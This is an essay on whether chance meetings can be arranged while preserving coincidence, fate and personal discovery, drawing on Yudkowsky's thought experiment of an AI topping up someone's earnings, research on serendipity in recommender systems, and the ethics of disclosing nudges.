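Some people value both chance and fate. *There But for the Grace of God* (Buffone, Gabriel and Poulin, 2016) proposes that believers find evidence of God by imagining how things could have gone differently. Its example is a woman who thinks that if she hadn't taken the bus that day, she would never have met her husband. She can consistently add that God meant them to meet, because her thought is only about what would have followed from missing the bus, and God may have made sure that she caught it.

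A person who values an event as fated faces a conflict if she also believes that she really might have missed it. Aquinas thought even this was consistent with fate. He says that fate can change when considered in terms of the causes through which God works. It is unchangeable only in the sense that if God foreknew an event, it will happen, which doesn't mean that nothing else could have happened. But a believer who thinks that God settles every detail in advance can't accept that the outcome was open in any stronger sense than this.

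Whether fate is compatible with coincidence depends on whether anyone intends what is fated. If God intended the meeting, it was a coincidence only in the everyday sense that no human planned it. If an impersonal order brought it about, nobody intended it, so it can be a coincidence even in the strict sense. Someone who wants freedom from control may prefer impersonal fate because no other agent fixes the course of her life.

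Fate can also mean that an outcome was likely to happen one way or another. If Ana and Ben had ten independent opportunities to meet over the years, each with a 30 per cent chance, the probability that they would meet at least once was 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. They could easily have missed each other in the bookshop, but they were almost bound to meet somewhere. Ana can therefore be amazed that they met that afternoon and still feel that she and Ben were inevitable. But a high probability doesn't give the meeting a purpose, which it would need if she wants it to have been meant.

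The table shows which beliefs about chance can be true together with each kind of fate, if nobody arranged the meeting.

| Kind of fate | No human being intended it | No agent intended it | It might never have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| God planned it | yes | no | disputed |
| An impersonal order made it certain | yes | yes | no |
| An impersonal order favoured it | yes | yes | yes |
| Many roads led to it | yes | yes | barely |

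In every row, Ana can feel both the surprise of an unsought find and the pleasure of her own discovery. Even if fate brought Ben to the shelf, she neither sought nor foresaw him, and she was still the one who noticed the book and spoke.

People have often used chance to find out what was fated. Daston describes how ancient Jews and early medieval Christians cast lots to learn God's will, a practice that theologians from Augustine onwards frowned on because it forced God to intervene. In Hinduism the gods gamble, but they cheat, because the stakes are too high to leave to chance. People who cast lots to learn God's will want no human being to choose the result so that God can choose it, not because they want it to be open.

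A woman who says she met her husband by pure accident and that it was meant to be may want something similar. On the most natural reading, she means that no human planned the meeting but something greater did. If an arranger brought it about by secretly sending her a voucher, then a human did plan it, and he cannot make it true that something greater did.

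## Choosing a way of arranging that leaves room for chance

An arranger can do nothing about fate, but his method affects almost everything else Ana might value. He could send two vouchers, draw a name from a list, open a reading evening, or persuade the council to put benches in the square outside the shop. Any of these might lead Ana to Ben, but they differ in how much he leaves to luck and to the people involved.

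Own discovery seems the easiest thing to leave to Ana, since in every version of the story she notices the book in Ben's hand and speaks. But suppose the arranger had asked the bookseller to introduce them if neither spoke within ten minutes, and had planned a dinner party in case that failed. Ana's remark still started the conversation, so the love affair came about partly through her own noticing and acting, but she would probably have ended up with Ben even if she had kept quiet. Similarly, a girl who cycles to the park has cycled there even if her father would have carried her had she stopped, but her arrival didn't depend on her pedalling.

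Ana may be content to have played a part, or she may want her part to have made a difference. If she wants the second, the arranger should apply a dependence test, asking whether the result would have changed if she had done less or acted differently. Suppose that with the vouchers alone, the chance of a love affair is 60 per cent if Ana speaks and still 10 per cent if she doesn't, because Ben might speak first. Speaking then raises the chance by 50 percentage points. With the bookseller and the dinner party in reserve, the chances might be 80 and 70 per cent. A love affair is now more likely whether or not she speaks, but speaking raises the chance by only 10 points.

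### The last $250

In *Free to Optimize*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) gives an example that isolates this kind of dependence. A very powerful AI predicts that a person, left alone, will earn $999,750. Its goal is for her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250, and she earns the rest as she would have anyway. The question is how much of the result is her own doing.

He presents two views in a dialogue. On the first, she made 99.975 per cent of the money and the AI helped with the remaining 0.025 per cent. On the second, her efforts made no difference, because the AI would have given her the whole million even if she had done nothing.

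Suppose half the effort would have earned her half as much. The table shows her total under the AI's policy and under two others, in which the gift is the same however much she works.

| Effort | Earnings | Top-up to $1,000,000 | Flat gift of $250 | Flat gift of $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000,000 |
| Half | $499,875 | $1,000,000 | $500,125 | $1,499,875 |
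| Full | $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

If she works at full effort, she can't tell the top-up from the flat gift of $250, because she receives the same sum either way. The policies differ only in what would have happened if she had worked less. The flat gift of $1,000,000 is 4,000 times as large, yet every dollar she earns still adds a dollar to her total. The defender of the second view therefore says that an AI giving her $1,000,000 would have interfered less with her life than one using the top-up.

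The outcome can also depend on her effort to different degrees. If the AI made up half of any shortfall, she would have $500,000 with no effort and $999,875 with full effort, and each dollar she earned would add 50 cents to her total.

Defenders of the first view can reply that her total does depend on her work, because the AI gives her $250 and then leaves, so if she now stops working, $250 is all she will have. The answer to this reply draws on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if he foresees that you will take that box and leave another containing $1,000. People who take only the closed box often reason that the predictor's act varies with their decision, although he has already acted. In the same way, if she had been going to stop working, the AI would have foreseen it and given her a million dollars. The two sides disagree about whether to hold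 fixed the gift or the AI's way of deciding on it when they imagine her working less.

This difficulty seldom arises with human arrangers, because they can't predict people so well. A friend who gives her $250 in January based on a guess would have given the same amount if she had been about to spend the year in bed. To guarantee her a million, he would have to wait until December and make up the difference. In that case, both sides would agree that she would have had a million whatever she did.

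### Caring about how the helper decides

The dialogue also contains a serious objection. Suppose the AI gives her the flat $1,000,000 because it has calculated that this will bring her total to exactly $1,999,750, its target. The defender of the second view has to say that this AI constrains her more than one that gave the same sum without aiming at a total. But the gift, her work and the result are the same in both cases. The value of her achievement then seems to depend on the details of the AI's reasoning, and it is hard to see how anyone could help a person with such particular wishes.

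Yudkowsky replies that people care about the method in some matters and not in others. Someone trying to cure cancer wants it cured and shouldn't mind who does it. But a person who would rather earn a million dollars than receive it cares how she gets it, and a helper who wants to give her what she values has to respect that. He adds that the reasoning behind a gift affects what is given, since an AI with no target of $1,000,000 would hardly have given exactly $250.

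A reader's comment beneath the essay suggests, more simply, that the woman's achievement depends on what the AI would have done if she had put in more or less effort, which we can describe without mentioning the AI's reasoning. Another comment adds that the difference in results should be proportional to the difference in her effort. These suggestions seem better because they replace a question about the helper's mind with one about how he would treat her. Ana, for example, can ask whether there was a backup dinner party, and the bookseller may know.

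The simpler answer works when someone wants to discover a thing for herself, but not when she wants a coincidence. A woman who wants a meeting that nobody intended cares what the arranger had in mind, even if he would have acted the same way without intending the meeting. He can't satisfy her by promising to leave her alone afterwards.

### Help through stable rules

Yudkowsky identifies two dangers when a strong agent helps a weaker one. The help may be so thorough that a person's choices no longer affect whether she gets the results she wants, or she may find it so dependable that she stops trying. Some people with $100 million in a trust fund still have plenty they could do but too little reason to do it. Ana might likewise stop talking to strangers if she knew that her friend would always arrange for her to meet another man.

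The second danger depends on what she believes, so a helper could pretend that he wouldn't step in and then step in anyway if things went badly. Yudkowsky rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

His own proposal is to improve the rules of the world and then leave people alone. The rules should be stable, and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own purposes. He contrasts gravity with a god. People pray to a god for special treatment, but they learn how gravity works and build their aeroplanes accordingly. He sees a similar merit in judges who follow precedent, because people can plan their lives around a predictable law even if it isn't the best one. A reader makes the same point about unemployment benefit, preferring a fixed weekly sum to an official who decides how much money would be good for each claimant.

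Rules can fail this standard too. Yudkowsky admits that modern law does, because nobody can know all of it. Another reader worried that rules good enough to improve life would be so complicated that following them would feel like living under an alien mind. Someone replied that people need to be able to understand the rules, even if they can't understand the process that produced them.

Rules also don't ensure any particular person's happiness. Benches in the square may bring a dozen couples together and still leave Ana lonely. Yudkowsky offers stable rules only as a minimum that any better kind of help would have to match. An arranger who cares about Ana may reasonably want to do more for her.

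An arranger can also set a task and leave the result to the person. *Deep Utopia* (Hammerton, 2024) reviews the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, about a society in which AI could do almost anything better than people. Bostrom suggests that AI could design absorbing challenges for people, which he calls artificial purpose. Such a challenge passes the dependence test if people can really fail it. Parents who hide Easter eggs leave their daughter something to discover, but if they keep slipping eggs into her basket until she has ten, her searching doesn't affect the total. Hammerton expects some people would still ask what the point is when all human effort is redundant. Ana has less reason to ask, because nobody else could fall in love with Ben for her.

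### Four ways of arranging a meeting

The table is ordered from the most control to the least. It leaves out fate and applies only if the arranger doesn't force the result after the meeting.

| Method | What it can satisfy | How it goes wrong | How that shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting the event | felt chance, unsought find, own discovery | he misjudges Ana, or she sees through it | her lucky meetings fit his idea of her too well |
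| Drawing from a chosen list | the same, with an open outcome as to whom she meets | the list is too narrow, or he redraws | the names vary but the kind of person doesn't |
| Raising the rate of encounters | all six, if she doesn't come in order to meet someone | people attend but don't meet, or meetings become unavoidable | guests leave with the friends they came with, or shy and outgoing guests do equally well |
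| Fixing general rules | all six | shy people gain little, or he makes exceptions | the same few people benefit, or he can't explain a rule without mentioning Ana |

If Ana wants only to feel that something happened by chance, or to find something she wasn't looking for, the arranger's most reliable method is to select the event. If she wants coincidence or freedom from control, the arranger has to stop choosing people for her and accept that she may never meet Ben.

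#### Selecting the event

In *Towards a taxonomy for designing serendipity in personalized news feeds*, Reviglio sorts the methods online platforms use to select things for people. In one, which he calls hyper-personalised serendipity, a system uses a person's profile to offer her a lucky find. For example, someone sees a film at the cinema and later comes across a review of it online. She may be delighted, but if she realises that the platform was tracking her, the find will seem less unexpected and she may trust the platform less.

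Matching two people too closely can therefore reveal that someone arranged their meeting. If Ben shares Ana's profession, loves her favourite novelist and is reading her grandmother's book, she may suspect a setup. An arranger who tries to make the meeting perfect also controls details that would otherwise have been real coincidences. He would do better to get both of them into the shop and leave the rest to chance.

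Reviglio describes a worse version, sensational serendipity, which surprises people but brings them nothing of value and often exploits their weaknesses. A platform can scatter appealing posts unpredictably among dull ones so that users keep scrolling and see more advertisements. A dating service could similarly send Ana a promising stranger just often enough to keep her subscribing. She would keep having the feeling of chance. The sign of this failure would be a long run of exciting meetings that led nowhere while she kept paying.

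#### Drawing from a chosen list

How surprising a draw can be depends on the list. Reviglio calls recommendations that are less likely to suit the person, from near misses to items picked at random, pseudo-personalised serendipity. He thinks they offer more unexpected finds but also waste time, distract and frustrate. An arranger with 100 names faces the same trade-off. A list of quiet men who read novels is safe, while a longer, odder list would give Ana a better chance of liking someone nobody would have thought of for her.

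To learn how people experience recommendations, Binst and two colleagues interviewed 17 frequent users in Belgium between July and December 2024 about valuable discoveries and bad experiences on platforms such as Spotify, Netflix and Instagram. In their account, a find is fortuitous if the user wasn't looking for it and it was also unexpected, hard to find alone, or suited to an interest she didn't know she had. It is refreshing if it is new to her, differs from her usual choices, or revives an old taste. It is enriching if it intrigues, inspires, helps or moves her without doing harm.

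Several participants complained of systems that kept showing them one subject. One man had liked a few posts while he was sad, and within a day or two the platform was showing him page after page of depressing ones. Another said he felt trapped when a couple of likes brought a flood of similar videos. Each post may have been new, but the kind was predictable. Even a perfectly random draw among 100 similar people has this fault.

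But a find didn't have to be far from a person's usual taste. One man discovered a new wave band from Belarus through a feature that plays songs similar to one the listener likes, and he now goes to a festival in The Hague every year. Another came across a Taylor Swift song in a video trend, remembered liking it, and ended up collecting her records. An arranger could likewise put Ana back in touch with someone she had once liked, and she might treasure that as much as meeting a stranger.

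The researchers also warn against judging a find by adding up scores for its three qualities, since a very high score on one can hide the absence of another. They suggest setting a minimum score for each quality. For example, a man who is entirely unexpected but entirely unsuitable should not count as a partial success.

These interviews can't show whether people want the chance to be real. The researchers assumed that users make serendipitous finds unintentionally, and a platform had selected most of the items for the people who treasured them. So the findings mainly concern the feeling of chance and finds that people weren't looking for. There were also only 17 participants, 10 of them aged 20 to 30, and some knew the interviewer, though they didn't know the research was about serendipity.

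#### Raising the rate of encounters

An arranger can give people more opportunities to meet without choosing who meets whom. *Designing for Serendipity* (Smets, 2023) describes how the film studio Pixar put all its employees' mailboxes in the central atrium so that staff would run into one another. Seats2meet, a Dutch network of shared offices, gives free desks to people willing to share their knowledge and contacts.

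The obvious risk of leaving room for chance is that nothing happens. Smets cites research on shared offices designed to increase chance encounters, which found that the encounters don't necessarily take place. The person who runs the reading evening couldn't tell this from attendance figures, so they should watch whether strangers talk to each other, and perhaps ask a month later whether any have met again.

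Too many encounters can cause trouble too. Suppose that each encounter with a suitable stranger has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a relationship if Ana usually starts conversations, and a 1 per cent chance if she hangs back. The table shows the probability of at least one relationship in a year, assuming the encounters are independent.

| Encounters a year | If she starts conversations | If she hangs back | Difference |
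|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 46.0% | 11.4% | 34.6 points |
| 24 | 70.8% | 21.4% | 49.4 points |
| 72 | 97.5% | 51.5% | 46.0 points |
| 240 | 100.0% | 91.0% | 9.0 points |

Going from 12 encounters to 24 helps Ana and also makes her own conduct matter more. At 240, she will almost certainly find someone even if she barely speaks. She then contributes almost nothing to the result, much as with the top-up to $1,000,000, even though nobody has steered her towards a particular man. The arranger should stop well before that point if she values own discovery, but he might carry on if she is shy and mainly wants company.

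He could also help her notice more of the opportunities she already has. McBirnie (2008), in *Seeking serendipity*, distinguishes the process of serendipity from people's perception of it and suggests that teachers of information skills could develop that perception. A friend who encourages Ana to look up from her phone in bookshops helps her without choosing whom she meets.

#### Fixing general rules

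Rules and buildings affect chance even when nobody has thought about it. Smets points out that libraries that sort returned books automatically no longer have trolleys of mixed books for readers to browse. The Mansueto Library stores books by size in its basement and fetches them when readers request them by computer. This is efficient for readers who know what they want, but they can't come across the book on the next shelf. An arranger with influence over a library might leave more room for chance by keeping some shelves open than by planning particular discoveries.

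Arranging for surprise can also make things harder for people who know what they want. A shop that shelves its books in a surprising order may delight people who are browsing but frustrate someone who needs one title in a hurry. Smets mentions a similar conflict in search engines, where an interesting answer to another question gets in the way of answering the question the user asked. The arranger can reduce the conflict by also providing an ordinary way to find things, such as a catalogue.

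Someone who has one person in mind is especially tempted to make exceptions. A shopkeeper who stays open until eight every Thursday is following a rule, but if he stays open late only on the Thursday when Ben will be passing, he has selected an event.

### Who wants the serendipity, and for whom?

So far the arranger has been thinking of Ana, but most people who design for chance also have other purposes. Smets reviewed 111 articles on the subject and argues that researchers have paid too little attention to designers' reasons. She proposes asking who wants what kind of serendipity for whom, and distinguishes four aims, any of which a reading evening could have.

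- *An ideal.* A friend opens the evening because he wants each guest to find something good.
- *A common good.* The council pays for it because a town where strangers talk is less lonely and divided.
- *A mediator.* The bookshop runs it because people who enjoy chance meetings come back and buy books.
- *A feature.* A club sells tickets to people who want chance meetings, so without such meetings it has nothing to sell.

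One design can serve several groups at once. Smets's example is Spotify's weekly playlist of unfamiliar songs, which pleases listeners, brings little-known artists an audience, and creates a good mood that the company can sell to advertisers.

A self-interested aim doesn't stop a meeting from being a coincidence. A bookseller who cares only about sales has no reason to mind whether Ana talks to Ben or to someone else, so he may leave more room for chance than an aunt who loves Ana. The risk is that he will stop giving strangers the chance to chat if seating them in rows to hear a famous author sells more books.

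Smets calls this threat misalignment. Designers may use serendipity in ways that hurt the people it was meant for, or drop it when something else serves their purpose better. A second threat is commodification. When many companies promise lucky finds and don't deliver them, people stop believing the promise. She thinks a surprise can survive being expected, and cites a bookshop that advertised its design for serendipity and still gave visitors serendipitous experiences. The problem arises when the playlist disappoints week after week. Since no design can guarantee a lucky find, the club should advertise an evening among strangers rather than promise a husband.

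The third threat is missing incentives, which she considers most serious when serendipity is a common good. Everyone may benefit from a town where people meet by accident, while nobody earns enough from it to keep it going. She suggests public funding or regulation may be needed.

Smets suspects that altruistic aims are more common in academic articles than in practice, but she acknowledges that her categories come from the literature and that real designers probably have mixed motives. An arranger can still use these categories to examine his own motives. If he wants Ana to be happy but would be disappointed to hear that she had met someone at a rival shop, he wants something else as well.

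### What to tell the person

An arranger can disclose his policy, disclose each arranged event, or say nothing. *The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens 2008) draws a similar distinction for nudges, which steer people by changing how their choices are presented. In its main example, a school puts healthy food first in the cafeteria line because pupils tend to take what they see first. The school could announce that it uses such methods or make each use recognisable.

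Bovens requires only that a watchful person could recognise each nudge and see what it was for. He thinks an announcement alone isn't enough. A government could announce that it was putting subliminal images into television programmes, but viewers would still be unable to notice any particular image, and the government might start slipping in advertisements for itself. He doesn't demand a sign beside the salads, because he thinks these techniques work best when people aren't thinking about them.

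The voucher disguised as part of a mass promotion fails this standard, because Ana could examine it carefully and still be misled. A voucher with her friend's name on it would pass, though she might then guess the plan. The reading evening passes easily, because anyone who walks in can see that its purpose is for people to talk.

In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) reviewed experiments on disclosure and found that telling people about a nudge rarely made it less effective. In one exception, the share of participants who gave part of a small bonus to charity fell from 62 to 50 per cent when the nudge was disclosed. But disclosures often failed to inform people. In several studies, no more than about half the participants correctly answered simple questions about what they had been told.

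This is limited comfort for someone planning a chance meeting, because most of the experiments used defaults, which are options people get unless they choose something else. A default can still work on someone who knows about it, because accepting it saves effort, but disclosure spoils a surprise. If a friend tells Ana that a man called Ben will be in the bookshop at three, the friend has arranged an introduction, and the meeting will neither feel like chance to Ana nor be an unsought find.

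Telling Ana afterwards preserves the surprise, but it may lower her opinion of whoever arranged it. Michaelsen reports two experiments in which people thought worse of those behind a nudge when they learned of it only after choosing, while some studies of advance disclosure found no such harm. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, customers also enjoyed a supposedly random product less once they knew a marketer had selected it. A friend who plans to tell Ana later should therefore get her general permission first.

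Later disclosure can address the doubts the policy creates. If Ana knows only that her friend will arrange one of her next ten meetings, she has a reason to doubt all ten. Suppose he also promises that three months after any meeting he arranges, he will tell her he arranged it. She will still be surprised at the time, and after three months of silence she can be confident that a meeting was an accident, as nine of the ten will be. The promise is useful only if he keeps it even when the arranged meeting has led to love, which is when he would least want to tell her.

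Ana could also control when the policy applies. She could tell her friends that they may surprise her this spring but not while she is recovering from a divorce, which would give her back some freedom from control. Reviglio mentions a similar proposal by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a "serendipity button" that would let people on social media opt in to unfamiliar news and opinions.

Saying nothing is easiest to defend if Ana has said that she wants the feeling of chance and would rather not know where it came from. If she later asks her friend directly, that is good evidence that she now wants to know.

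An arranger who uses shared places and general rules can usually disclose everything. The shop can say on its poster for the reading evening that it hopes strangers will meet and has matched nobody. Ana's meeting with Ben will still be a coincidence, but it may be less of an unsought find because the poster has put the idea of meeting someone into her head. If she cares more about making an unsought find than about knowing the evening's purpose, the shop could advertise only the books and explain the rest to anyone who asks.
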